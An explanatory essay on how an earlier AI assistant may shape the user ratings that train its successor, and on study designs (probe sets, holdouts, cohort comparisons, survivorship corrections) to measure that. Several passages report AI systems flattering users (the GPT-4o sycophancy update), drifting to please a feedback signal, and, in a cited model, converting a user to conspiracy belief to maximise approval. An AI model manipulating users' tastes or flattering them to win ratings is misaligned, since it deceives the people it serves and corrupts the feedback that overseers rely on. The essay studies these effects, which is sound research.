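# Comparing new users, long-term users and holdout groups to find out whether an AI assistant created the preferences in its feedback

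## How an earlier model can shape the ratings that train the next one

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT starts out as a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. The company that builds it then trains it further on human judgements, so that its replies suit the people who read them. These judgements include which of two replies a person prefers, whether they pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and whether they left a heart. Many of the people who now give them have used earlier versions of the same assistant for months or years. They brought some of their tastes with them and may have picked up others from the assistant. To find out how much of each its ratings reflect, the company has to compare people whose past use differs.

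### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company releases an assistant that writes warm, long replies. Nora, who has never used an assistant, signs up in January and finds it a little gushing. By June she is used to it, and a short, plain answer seems curt to her. When she is asked to choose the better of two replies, she picks the warm, long one. Many other users do the same. The company trains its next model on those choices, so that model writes even warmer, longer replies, and the following year's ratings come from people who have grown used to them.

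*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three parts. First, people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt. Next, the company trains a reward model, a second program that learns from these comparisons to score any reply. Finally, the company adjusts the assistant to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version. To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use what *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a Bradley-Terry model, in which the first reply's score minus the second's is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first.

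Suppose that 55 of 100 people would pick the warm reply before using the assistant, and that changes of taste like Nora's raise this to 65 after six months. The warm reply's lead in score would rise from 0.20 (odds of 55 to 45) to 0.62 (odds of 65 to 35). A shift of ten people in a hundred would triple the advantage that the next model can gain from warmth, and the company couldn't tell from the score why their preferences changed.

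There is good evidence that training on ratings can pass the preferences in them on to the next model. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used the hearts that users of its chatbot leave on about 0.1% of messages. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would earn a heart, trained versions of the chatbot that gave this prediction different weights, and randomly assigned users to them. The version with the most weight on hearts drew 28% more of them than the version with none, and its tone had become more "positive and bubbly". It also said goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart as they close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one, and after training their share of the assistant's messages rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The researchers took care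 to keep message length from affecting the results, and it changed by 2% at most, so their trial supports the part of Nora's story about warmth but gives no evidence on length.

Han and colleagues contrast their method with standard RLHF, where the raters are expert annotators who follow written guidelines. An earlier model has less influence on those ratings, because an annotator need not have used the assistant. Its influence grows as companies turn to their users' reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, for which the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. The company thought that several changes had together caused this, and it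 noted that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, reproduces an earlier statement in which the company admitted that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time".

GPT-4o is also the closest public example of the full feedback loop. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as the default. VentureBeat reported that users organised under the hashtag #Keep4o, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* described people who had developed an affinity for the old model's persona and felt bereft. OpenAI brought the model back for a time. When it announced the final retirement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that some paying users had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", and that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This account shows an earlier model's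 users influencing its successors, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4o created their liking for warmth. People who had always liked warm replies would have grown attached to the same model and sent in the same complaints.

Newer methods could shorten the cycle. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that updates a model directly from how a user responds to its previous replies, without any ratings. In one test, the researchers trained a single model over 1,500 interactions and introduced three user preferences in turn, for 500 interactions each. The model learned each new preference and kept the earlier ones. Because the researchers supplied the preferences themselves, the test could not have shown a user's preferences shifting towards the model. With a real user, the model and the user could each adapt to the other within the same week.

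### The assumption that preferences stay fixed

Standard training assumes that a rating measures a preference the user already had. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls this the static-preference assumption. Existing techniques describe what a person wants with one reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing the AI system might do, and assume that this rule stays the same before, during and after the person's interaction with the system. Recent work still relies on a similar assumption. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for fitting a model to an individual user, searches the user's past corrections for a stable component that points towards replies the user will like better in future. It allows for goals that change along the way, but a stable taste that the model itself had taught the user would fit the hypothesis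 of a stable component just as well.

Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption that a person's preferences stay fixed. The usual model, a Markov decision process, has states of the world, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their version adds the person's cognitive state, which covers whatever affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change the person as well as the world, and the same action can receive a different score depending on her cognitive state when she judges it.

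The paper's main example is a man called Bob and a system that can show him conspiracy theories. Bob currently scores the first such item at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further item at +100. If the system scores each item by Bob's opinion at the time, its running total is −100, then 0, then +100, and it keeps rising. Any system that maximises the total over three or more steps will therefore convert Bob, even though the original Bob would not have wanted it to start. His objection counts only once, and his later approval outweighs it. Nora's case is a milder version. A system that maximises her approval over the year could benefit from a few weeks of warmth that slightly irritates her, if she then comes to like it.

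One objection is that developers mostly train assistants on one response at a time, and training that rewards only the current response gives a system no incentive to shape users' tastes for later. Carroll and colleagues accept that standard RLHF can be read as "myopic" in this way, but they also prove a result about recommender systems that makes this less reassuring. Suppose a system always picks the item with the best predicted long-term result, such as the total viewing time of a session, and is repeatedly retrained on the data it produces. If its predictions are accurate enough, its behaviour approaches that of a system that plans far ahead. They warn that accurate predictions are hard to get and that real environments keep shifting. The result also requires a long-term measure, so it would bear on an assistant that a company tunes for retention, and much less on one tuned only for a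 thumbs-up on the current reply.

The loop can occur without such an incentive. If six months of warm replies happen to change what Nora likes, her June ratings will differ from her January ratings whether or not training rewarded the change. Collecting new ratings doesn't necessarily undo the change. Once Bob believes the conspiracies, he will ask for more of them, and Carroll and colleagues point out that a newly trained reward model may simply record that preference.

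A rater's choice reflects beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so a reward model trained on it learns all three. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which researchers primed people to hold different beliefs about what an AI agent could do, and the people's preferences shifted by a statistically significant amount. If Nora picks the longer reply, her click doesn't show whether she has come to enjoy long replies or to believe that a short reply means the assistant has skipped something.

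*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) extends the feedback loop from one person to a population, using a mathematical model in which an AI adviser and a number of people try to estimate the same unknown quantity. The adviser gives each person's opinion a weight λ₁, and each person gives the adviser's opinion a weight λ₂. People treat the adviser's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier views, so they count those views twice. When the number of people times λ₁ times λ₂ exceeds 1, the group's estimates never settle on the true value. With 100 people, two weights just above 0.1 are enough. The mathematical model describes beliefs about a fact, whereas a preference for warmth has no true value, but the problem of double counting still applies. A company that treats its users' ratings as independent evidence of what people want may be measuring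 preferences that its earlier AI model helped create.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in real use, in about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had over a year on a site offering ChatGPT's models. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. On their main measure, the trend bent downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a new model version. The other results were mixed. Over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 conversations but rose among GPT-3.5 conversations, and when the researchers tracked individual heavy users, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant fall. They call the evidence early-stage, since other things that changed over the same months could have caused the shifts in trend, and they suggest that AI companies run randomised studies because they are well placed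 to do so.

### Two histories for one person

Nora used the assistant from January to June. To say that it changed her taste is to say that her taste would now be different if she had not used it and everything else about her in January had been the same. Her exposure history is the record of which models she used before giving a rating and how much she used each. The reference history is the exposure history that the investigator chooses as a baseline, such as no use of this assistant. Her native preference is what she would prefer under the reference history, and an induced preference is the part of her present preference that she would not have under that history. These definitions leave open whether native preferences deserve more authority than induced ones.

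Whether a preference is native or induced depends on the baseline. If Nora had spent the previous year with a rival company's equally warm chatbot, her liking for warmth might be native when the baseline is "no use of this assistant" and induced when it is "no use of any AI". Few people today could serve as the second baseline. Native preferences can also change over time. Nora would have changed somewhat between January and June even without the assistant, through a new job or boredom, and those changes are part of her native preference in June. Carroll and colleagues define influence the same way, by comparing the person with how she would have developed had the system done nothing, and they concede that it can be hard to say in practice what "nothing" is.

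The comparison can be written down compactly. Let *a* be the warm reply and *b* the plain one, and let Y(a,b;h) be a person's judgement between them after exposure history h: 1 if she picks *a*, 0 if she picks *b*. With h₀ as the reference history, the history effect is

average of [ Y(a,b;h) − Y(a,b;h₀) ]

over the people in question. The two replies stay the same on both sides of the minus sign. That matters because past use also changes what people ask for. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, points out that users may have learned under a previous model not to bring it certain tasks, so ratings from everyday use can differ simply because they concern different prompts.

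Here is how the earlier figures of 65 and 55 could come about among 100 people, again with invented numbers.

| Choice after six months' use | Choice under the reference history | People |
|---|---|---|
| warm | warm | 50 |
| warm | plain | 15 |
| plain | warm | 5 |
| plain | plain | 30 |

After six months' use, 65 of 100 people choose the warm reply, whereas 55 would have chosen it under the reference history, so the history effect is ten percentage points. Of the 65 votes for warmth that reach the reward model, 50 would have been cast anyway and 15 are induced.

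Nobody can fill in such a table from data, because Nora has one past and an investigator can observe her choice in only one of the two columns. Every design therefore needs a substitute for the missing column. Investigators can use newcomers, if they resemble what the long-term users would be like without the assistant, or the same person's earlier ratings, if nothing else has changed her in the meantime. A holdout, a randomly chosen group from which the company withholds a model or feature that others receive, shows what similar people prefer without it. People randomly given a different model show what similar people prefer after a different history.

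Random assignment helps because it makes exposure to the assistant independent of a person's original taste. People who like warm replies are more likely to choose a warm assistant and keep using it, so its users would favour warmth even if it had changed nobody. Suppose that 5,500 of 10,000 people would choose the warm reply at the outset, and the company splits the 10,000 into random halves and gives the assistant to one half. Each half will contain about 2,750 of the people who prefer the warm reply, and in 19 splits out of 20 the number will be within 50 of that. The halves will also be similar in age, mood, earlier use of other chatbots and traits that no one thought to measure. If, six months later, 65% of the half with the assistant and 55% of the half without it choose the warm reply from the same pair, chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, provided that people in both halves have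 kept answering.

The two groups have to judge the same replies. Han and colleagues also randomised, but each of their groups reacted to replies from its own version of the model. Their 28% therefore mainly reflects the direct effect of the model in use at the time, and cannot be used to measure how far anyone's taste had moved. Even a well-run randomised comparison using the same replies measures only the average change. A ten-point shift towards warmth could mean that 15 people in 100 moved towards it and five moved away, or that ten moved towards it and nobody moved away.

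## Choosing what the groups will judge

The thumbs-up ratings that a company already has from users' own conversations don't show whether using the assistant changed anyone's taste, because newcomers and long-term users were rating different replies. If newcomers press thumbs-up on 60% of the replies they rate, and people with six months' use on 68%, the gap could come from the replies themselves.

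Long-term users' conversations can differ from other users' in many ways. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the assistant Claude, compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The long-term users were seven percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work, and more likely to refine a piece of work over several turns. Their conversations were also about five points more likely to succeed. This success gap was about three points among people doing the same narrow task, and about four after also adjusting for the model, country and type of use. Claude assessed whether each conversation had succeeded, so the gap could arise even if both groups liked the same things. Anthropic suggests that people may learn to get more out of an assistant as they use it. A user who has learned to write clearer requests will get better replies and press thumbs-up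 more often, even if her taste hasn't changed.

Nora may also be using a different model. Anthropic's paying customers used Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones, so groups with different tasks will tend to rate different models. An assistant that has stored notes about Nora can tailor its replies to her, which it can't do for someone who signed up this morning. Nora may also be a stricter or more generous judge than a newcomer. The company can adjust for the task and the model because it has records of both, but it has no record of how demanding each person is, so it does better to show everyone the same replies.

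### Building the probe set

A probe set is a fixed set of prompts with paired replies, which every group judges without knowing which model wrote them. The two replies to a prompt should differ in only one trait. Suppose a user asks how to talk to a flatmate about overdue rent. The plain reply might be: "You should tell her exactly how much she owes and when the rent was due, and then agree with her on a date by which she will pay it." The warm reply might be: "That sounds really awkward, and I hope it goes well for you! Tell her what she owes and when it was due, then agree on a date to pay." Both give the same advice at almost the same length. If the warm reply also told the user they were right to bring it up, the pair would test agreement as well as warmth.

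Other traits need their own precautions.

| Trait | What to change | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Add sympathy or encouragement | Keep the length and the advice the same |
| Length | Explain the same points more fully | Add no new facts |
| Agreement | Endorse the user's opinion before answering | Use questions on which informed people differ, so that agreeing isn't an error |
| Formatting | Turn paragraphs into headings and bullet points | Keep the wording the same |

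Length deserves the most care. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that each extra 100 characters in a first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a person would choose it. At those odds, if two replies were otherwise equal, one that was 100 characters longer would get 61% of the votes. The researchers didn't vary length on its own, so the longer replies may also have been better in other ways. Even so, a warm reply that is 100 characters longer than the alternative could win on length alone.

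An investigator can have a language model write the altered versions. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used one to make replies more assertive, wordier or more flattering. For some prompts, they set simple formatting rules that a program could check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. A program can't check as easily whether a reply has become warmer without changing in other ways, so a panel of people from outside the groups should rate every version for warmth, accuracy and usefulness. The investigator should then drop any pair in which a trait that was meant to stay the same has changed.

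The panel needs some training. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares the labels experts and crowd workers gave the same supportive replies. The experts thought one reply dismissed a person's emotions by treating her trouble as something everyone goes through. Four crowd workers gave that reply four different labels, including "Validating Emotions" and "Dismissing Emotions".

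The prompts should give people something to have a preference about. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who saw the same stock reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Greetings like this would add noise to both groups' ratings. It also helps to draw half the prompts from newcomers' everyday use and half from long-term users', so that neither group spends the session on unfamiliar tasks.

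### Showing the pairs

People often have opinions about AI that don't match their taste in text. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that readers tended to prefer passages that a language model had improved, particularly for clarity and excitement, although some of them expressed negative attitudes towards AI writing. If the pairs were labelled with the assistants' names, each group's choices would partly reflect its opinion of the companies.

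Removing the names may not hide the source equally well from both groups. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that five people who often used language models for writing recognised 92.7% of AI-generated articles, while four who didn't recognised 56.7%, close to chance. But *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found no significant link between how often people used AI and how well they did at a similar task. Neither study tested whether long-term users can recognise their own assistant among several. The same model should write both replies in a pair, so that they differ less in recognisable ways. At the end of the session, the investigator can ask people which assistant they think wrote the replies.

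Each person should see the warm reply on the left for a random half of the pairs, because position slightly affects even careful readers' choices. When Kirk and colleagues showed four models side by side, people ranked the last one first 28.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if position had no effect.

Every group also needs the same question and instructions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) asked people to compare short journeys by a vehicle in a simple game. In some settings, changing only the wording of the question moved their choices significantly towards the rule the researchers had in mind, and training them to follow a rule had a stronger effect. A question about two chat replies leaves less room for competing rules than these choices between sequences of moves. The paper also cites earlier findings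 that people change their answers when they believe a system will learn from them. If the company tells long-term users that they are helping to improve the assistant, it should tell newcomers the same.

Sessions should be short. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that people's accuracy at judging news articles fell after about 30 in a row. Its 1,054 participants made only 2,318 judgements, about two each, so few can have judged 30 articles, and that number is a rough guide at best. Six pairs for each of the four traits, plus three repeats, would make 27 pairs. For more variety, the investigator can give each person a random draw from a larger bank of pairs, as long as both groups draw from the same bank.

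The repeats show how consistent the answers are. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and favoured the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one reply "much better". That filter is unsuitable for investigating a history effect, because past use may well act by changing slight preferences. It would also keep different pairs for each group if one group says "much better" more readily.

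### Why a choice is safer than a score

Suppose people score each reply from 0 to 100 instead of choosing between two. Newcomers give the warm reply 62 on average and the plain one 60. Long-term users have the same tastes but add 5 points to everything, so they give 67 and 65. A company that compared only the scores for warm replies would find a rise of 5 points and might mistake it for a growing taste for warmth. If it asked people to choose, it would find no difference between the groups, because adding 5 points to both scores doesn't change which is higher.

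Subtracting the plain reply's score from the warm one's would also remove the 5 points, but it wouldn't remove every difference in how people use the scale. If long-term users spread their scores twice as widely, their two-point preference for warmth becomes four points, even though nobody has changed which reply they prefer. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, the economists Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) measure such differences in well-being surveys with calibration questions. These are designed to have the same objective answer for everyone, so differences in the answers reveal how people use the scale.

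There is some direct evidence that choices are steadier than scores. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways, with five experts for each type of painting. Agreement was 0.795 with choices and 0.697 with scores, where 1 means that all the experts rank the paintings identically. The experts made 45,900 choices and gave only 3,750 scores, but the researchers report that choices still produced more agreement when they compared equal numbers of each. Experts on painting are very different from casual users of a chatbot, so the size of the advantage may differ for those users.

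When Tripathi and colleagues tested language models as judges, adding assertiveness, wordiness or flattery to a rejected reply flipped the judge's choice between two replies in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% when the judge scored each reply separately. This sensitivity to style is a fault when measuring accuracy, but it can help a probe set, which is meant to detect tastes in style, if people react in a similar way. However, seeing two replies together may make warmth seem more important to Nora than it would in daily use, where she reads one reply at a time. The investigator also can't tell from a choice whether she finds both replies poor. Scores for a few single replies would help with both problems, provided the investigator doesn't use them to compare the groups' averages.

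Companies also usually train reward models on choices, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often keep ratings as extra information.

### Separating the trait from the exposure

Researchers who study consumer choice describe each option by its traits and estimate how much weight people give to each. *A step-by-step guide to design, implement, and analyze a discrete choice experiment* (2020) sets out the usual theory. An option's value to a person is the weighted sum of its traits plus a part that the researcher can't observe, and the person picks the option with the higher total. With a standard assumption about the unobserved part, the choice between two replies that differ in one trait follows

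logit P(a chosen over b) = (β + γE)d

P is the probability that a person picks reply *a*, and its logit is the logarithm of the odds, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The trait difference d is how much warmer *a* is than *b*, measured in steps on the panel's scale. E is 1 for exposed users, who have the exposure history under study, and 0 for newcomers. β is how much each step of warmth changes the log odds for newcomers, and γ is the additional change for exposed users.

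If d = 1, β = 0.20 and γ = 0.30, the logit for newcomers is 0.20 (odds of 1.22 to 1), so they choose the warmer reply 55% of the time. For exposed users, the logit is 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 (odds of 1.65 to 1), so they choose it 62% of the time. If the warm replies were two steps warmer instead of one (d = 2), the shares would be 60% and 73%.

The same γ can produce a much smaller gap if the replies are badly matched in quality. Suppose the plain reply contains a mistake that adds 2.0 to the warm reply's lead in both groups. Newcomers would then choose the warm reply 90% of the time and exposed users 92%, so the percentages would barely show a real difference in taste. The comparison is most likely to detect such a difference when the paired replies are close in quality.

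γ is the difference between the two groups in log odds, and it equals the history effect only if the groups are otherwise comparable. A γ of 0.30 could also arise because people who already liked warmth chose the assistant.

The groups might also understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Repeating pairs won't reveal this, because people can apply their own meanings consistently. Asking which reply they would rather receive is safer, as is interviewing a few people from each group about how they decided.

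Exposed users may also just choose more consistently. After months of reading replies, they may notice differences that newcomers miss, and their choices will then look less random for every trait at once. *Robustly estimating the marginal likelihood for cognitive models via importance sampling* (2019) applies a choice model that separates this kind of consistency from taste. With a probe set, researchers can more simply compare the weights a group gives to two traits. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) explains that choice data can't determine the absolute size of the weights, so researchers usually look at their ratios. Here is how two different histories could lead to the same 0.50 for warmth.

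| Group | Weight on warmth | Weight on length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Exposed users who have come to like warmth | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Exposed users who only choose more consistently | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 |

A company that tested warmth alone could not tell the last two rows apart.

### Checking whether the difference matters for training

With enough people, even a tiny γ will be statistically significant. To see whether it would change the next model, the company can train one reward model on the newcomers' choices and another on the exposed users', then count how often the two disagree about which reply in a pair is better. Some disagreement is certain, because people don't always make the same choice when asked again three days later. The company can get a baseline by splitting one group at random, training a reward model on each half, and counting how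 often those two disagree.

Suppose each group has 2,000 people. The company splits the newcomers into two halves of 1,000, trains a reward model on each, and finds that the two models disagree on 9% of new pairs. It then trains a reward model on 1,000 exposed users and finds that it disagrees with the model from one half of the newcomers on 15%. If the gap persists over many fresh splits, the groups differ by more than noise. The numbers of people have to match, because a reward model trained on fewer choices is less reliable and will disagree more for that reason alone. The company should split the group by person, so that no one's habits affect both halves. It should also split the exposed users this way, in case their choices are noisier than the newcomers'.

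The new pairs should be ordinary ones, with replies that differ in several ways. In the worked example, newcomers favour the warmer reply 55% of the time and exposed users 62%, so accurate reward models of the two groups would always pick the same reply on pairs that differ only in warmth. The models can pick different replies when another difference favours the less warm one. If the plain reply is clearer, and clarity adds 0.30 to its score for both groups, the newcomers' model scores the warm reply 0.10 below the plain one, while the exposed users' model scores it 0.20 above.

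Counting reversals can understate the effect on training, which depends on the size of a lead as well as its direction. If exposed users supply 80% of the ratings, about 61% of all votes go to the warm reply, and warmth has a lead of 0.44 in a single reward model trained on everyone, more than twice the newcomers' 0.20. To see the consequences, the company can generate, say, 16 replies to each of several hundred prompts and record which reply each reward model scores highest. If the exposed users' model selects noticeably warmer replies, and models trained on two halves of one group don't differ in this way, the next assistant is likely to become warmer.

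### What a probe set misses

A fixed set of prompts leaves out the tasks that people care about most. Nora may not mind how an assistant answers a stranger's question about rent, but she may have firm views on how it edits her own letters. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) faced a similar problem when computer scientists judged long answers to research questions. The study first assigned the questions at random, then let the experts judge questions within their own expertise, and finally asked each expert to write five new questions on a topic they knew intimately.

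An investigator could adapt this by asking people in both groups to submit a few real prompts, preparing a warm and a plain reply to each, and having both groups judge every pair. The investigator could then see whether people choose differently on their own prompts. Some prompts will be too private to share, and a reply that relies on the assistant's stored notes about one user will make little sense to anyone else.

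Preferences in long conversations are harder to test. Nora may like one reply that opens with sympathy but be irritated when the tenth does too, and a probe set of single replies can't show that. The investigator can show everyone the same nine-turn conversation and ask them to choose the tenth reply, but they will be judging a conversation they didn't take part in. Letting people chat freely with a warm and a plain version of the assistant is closer to real use. But by the third turn, a newcomer and a long-term user will have written different things and received different replies, so their ratings will again reflect both what they like and how they use the assistant.

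## Comparing first-time users with long-term users

The easiest test is to give the same probe set, in the same week, to new users and to people who signed up at least six months ago. The new users' choices serve as an estimate of what the long-term users would choose if they had never used the assistant. The company doesn't have to withhold anything from anyone or wait six months for results. Suppose new users choose the warm reply 55% of the time and long-term users choose it 67.5% of the time. That 12.5-point gap doesn't by itself show that six months with a warm assistant made people fonder of warmth.

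That follows only if today's new users resemble the long-term users in their first week, and they may not. People who adopt a product early often have different tastes from people who adopt it later. Users who dislike the assistant tend to leave, so a survey six months on will miss most of them. Those who stay get better at using it, and a practised user may pick a different reply because she can do more with it. The assistant and public attitudes to AI have also changed. Any of these could produce a gap of 12.5 points or hide one that the assistant did cause.

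### Early adopters

*Misadventures in experiments for growth* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2019) uses a made-up music shop to show how badly early users can mislead a company. The shop sells single tracks online, and 80% of the page views in its test come from fans of electronic dance music. When the shop lists each song's beats per minute before the artist's name, the share of page views that end in a sale rises from 4% to 6%. That share rises from 4% to 7.1% among dance fans but falls from 4% to 1.5% among everyone else. Dance music makes up only 4% of the wider market, so with the market's mix of customers, the new layout would cut the sales rate from 4% to 1.7%.

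The early users of AI assistants are unusual too. In usage data Anthropic published in March 2026, the kinds of requests whose users had been signed up longest, on average, included AI research, managing software code and raising money for a startup. Newer users asked for haikus, sports scores and party food. The education needed to understand a user's messages rose by almost a year for each year since sign-up. Anthropic notes that long-term users chose to join early and may have been more technical from the start.

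If the company has recorded the trait that differs, it can reweight the groups. Suppose programmers choose the warm reply 40% of the time and everyone else chooses it 60% of the time, however long they have used the assistant. Programmers make up a quarter of newcomers and half of long-term users. Newcomers will then choose the warm reply 55% of the time and long-term users 50%, as though six months of use had made people like warmth less. If the company reweights the long-term users' answers so that programmers count for a quarter of the total, their average becomes 55% and the gap disappears.

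Reweighting makes estimates less precise, because it relies heavily on whichever people are scarce in the sample. In the music shop, the margin of error on the old layout's sales rate more than doubled, from 0.38 to 0.83 points, once the analysis gave most of the weight to the few customers who weren't dance fans. When many traits matter, The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog recommends a propensity-score model, which calculates a weight for each user from all the recorded traits together. Neither method helps with a trait that nobody recorded, and a company is unlikely to have recorded how much people liked warm replies before they signed up.

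### Users who leave

Survivorship distorts the comparison because the long-term group includes only users who stayed. Suppose 1,000 people sign up. Half choose the warm reply 80% of the time and half choose it 30% of the time, so the average is 55%. The assistant writes warm replies, and people who dislike warmth are more likely to stop using the assistant.

| People who signed up | At the start | Still there after six months | Left |
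|---|---|---|---|
| Choose warm 80% of the time | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Choose warm 30% of the time | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Average share choosing warm | 55% | 67.5% | 46.7% |

The 400 people who remain choose the warm reply 67.5% of the time. If this month's newcomers again average 55%, the company will find a gap of 12.5 points, even though nobody's taste has changed.

The company can avoid the mistake if it asks everyone to judge the probe set in their first week. It can then compare the current answers of people who stayed with their own first-week answers. In this example, they chose the warm reply 67.5% of the time both in their first week and now, so their tastes haven't changed. The company should also compare the first-week answers of people who stayed and people who left. Those who left chose the warm reply 46.7% of the time, 20.8 points less than those who stayed, so departures changed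 the mix of users.

As long as new and old cohorts started from the same average, the two comparisons add up to the whole gap:

gap = (stayers now − stayers in first week) + share who left × (stayers in first week − leavers in first week)

Here that is 0 + 0.6 × 20.8 = 12.5 points. If the users who stayed now chose the warm reply 72% of the time, the gap would be 17 points, with 4.5 from changes in their taste and 12.5 from other users leaving.

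A company that never collected first-week judgements can still estimate how much leavers and stayers would have to have differed to explain the whole gap, by dividing the gap by the share of users who left. If 60% left, a 12.5-point gap would require leavers to have been about 21 points less fond of warmth than stayers, which is plausible. If only 10% left, the difference would have to be 125 points, which is impossible. The same gap is therefore much stronger evidence of changed tastes in a service that keeps 90% of its users than in one that keeps 40%.

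Some people may stay because their taste is changing, so comparing long-term users with themselves in their first week doesn't remove every effect of others leaving. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 users would switch from preferring the plain reply to preferring the warm one after six months' use, nobody else would change, and all 100 are among the 400 who stay. Support for the warm reply would rise by 25 percentage points among those who stay, but it would have risen by only 10 points across all 1,000 if everyone had kept using the assistant. The 25-point rise is accurate for the people who now supply the ratings, but it overstates how much the assistant changes the preferences of people who try it.

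Departures can also feed the training loop described earlier without changing anyone's preferences. A reward model would give warmth a lead of 0.20 if trained on the original 1,000 users, but 0.73 if trained on the 400 who remain. The next assistant would then probably be warmer and lose more of the people who dislike warmth. The company would see the same drift in its ratings as if the assistant had created the taste. It could survey former users to recover the missing opinions, but it can't go back and survey Nora as she was in January.

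#### How departures distort ordinary product tests

*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) describes how an average over active users can hide the people a change has driven away. A company could therefore see a steady thumbs-up rate after releasing a warmer model even if the change had made some users leave. The paper's example is a streaming service that inserts advertisements between streams. The researchers added invented effects to real click records from 41,768 users, so that the advertisements raised clicks at first but also made people leave. Across 100 simulations, the first week of data showed a clear gain in clicks. The estimated long-run effect on people who stayed was close to zero, but the expected total clicks over all users' remaining time fell because fewer users remained to click.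 The researchers therefore treat a departure as information about the change being tested, whereas a standard analysis would often treat it as randomly missing data.

Random assignment alone doesn't prevent survivorship bias. If one version of a product drives away more people than the other, the remaining groups are no longer alike. In *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a paper from Microsoft, Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) list survivorship bias among the hazards of long randomised tests and warn that an apparent long-term result may owe more to such hazards than to any true difference between the versions. A comparison by tenure has the same problem, and its groups aren't randomly assigned at the start.

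*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) uses a mathematical model of a recommender system to examine how long these distortions can last. In the model, the same number of people join each period. At the end of each period, a user leaves with probability (1 − q)(1 − e), where q is the quality of the recommendations the user's group receives and e is the user's own hidden tendency to stay. Better recommendations keep people longer, so groups that the system serves well gradually become a larger share of its users.

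In one simulation, a new algorithm raises quality from 0.25 to 0.44 for the group that the old algorithm served badly, and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.70 for the group that the old one served well. At launch, average quality across existing users rises from 0.625 to 0.637 and fewer people leave, so a test run at that point favours the new algorithm on both measures. Over the following periods, people in the well-served group leave a little sooner than before, and the other group grows. By the model's formulas, average quality settles at 0.611, lower than before the change, and the number of users ends about 3.5% lower. The user count doesn't drop below its old level until the seventh period.

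For an AI assistant, this means that the long-term users a company surveys today are the ones earlier models retained. After the company releases a new model, the mix of people with six months' tenure can keep shifting for many months, even if each person's taste stays fixed. That shift alone could make two tenure comparisons from different times disagree. Ma also points out that developers train a new algorithm on data from users the old one kept, though he leaves the consequences to later research. His result is purely theoretical and assumes a mature service with a steady inflow of users. Many AI assistants are growing rapidly, and he says the result doesn't apply well to such services.

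#### What happened on Reddit

*Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) provides direct evidence of survivorship from 1.17 billion comments and 114 million submissions on the discussion site Reddit from 2007 to 2014. The researchers grouped users by the year they joined and by how long they eventually stayed. Within each year's cohort, the users who stayed longest had posted more from the start, and they didn't become more active over time. Average posting still rose with time on the site because less active users left. Comparing newcomers with five-year veterans would therefore wrongly suggest that Reddit turns people into frequent posters.

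Departures had the opposite effect on the length of comments. People who wrote longer comments tended to leave sooner, which would have pulled their cohort's average down. But after an initial drop, the average rose in every cohort, including among people who stayed for the same number of years. So departures hid part of a real increase in the length of individuals' comments. An investigator who suspects survivorship can't assume that the true effect is smaller than the gap.

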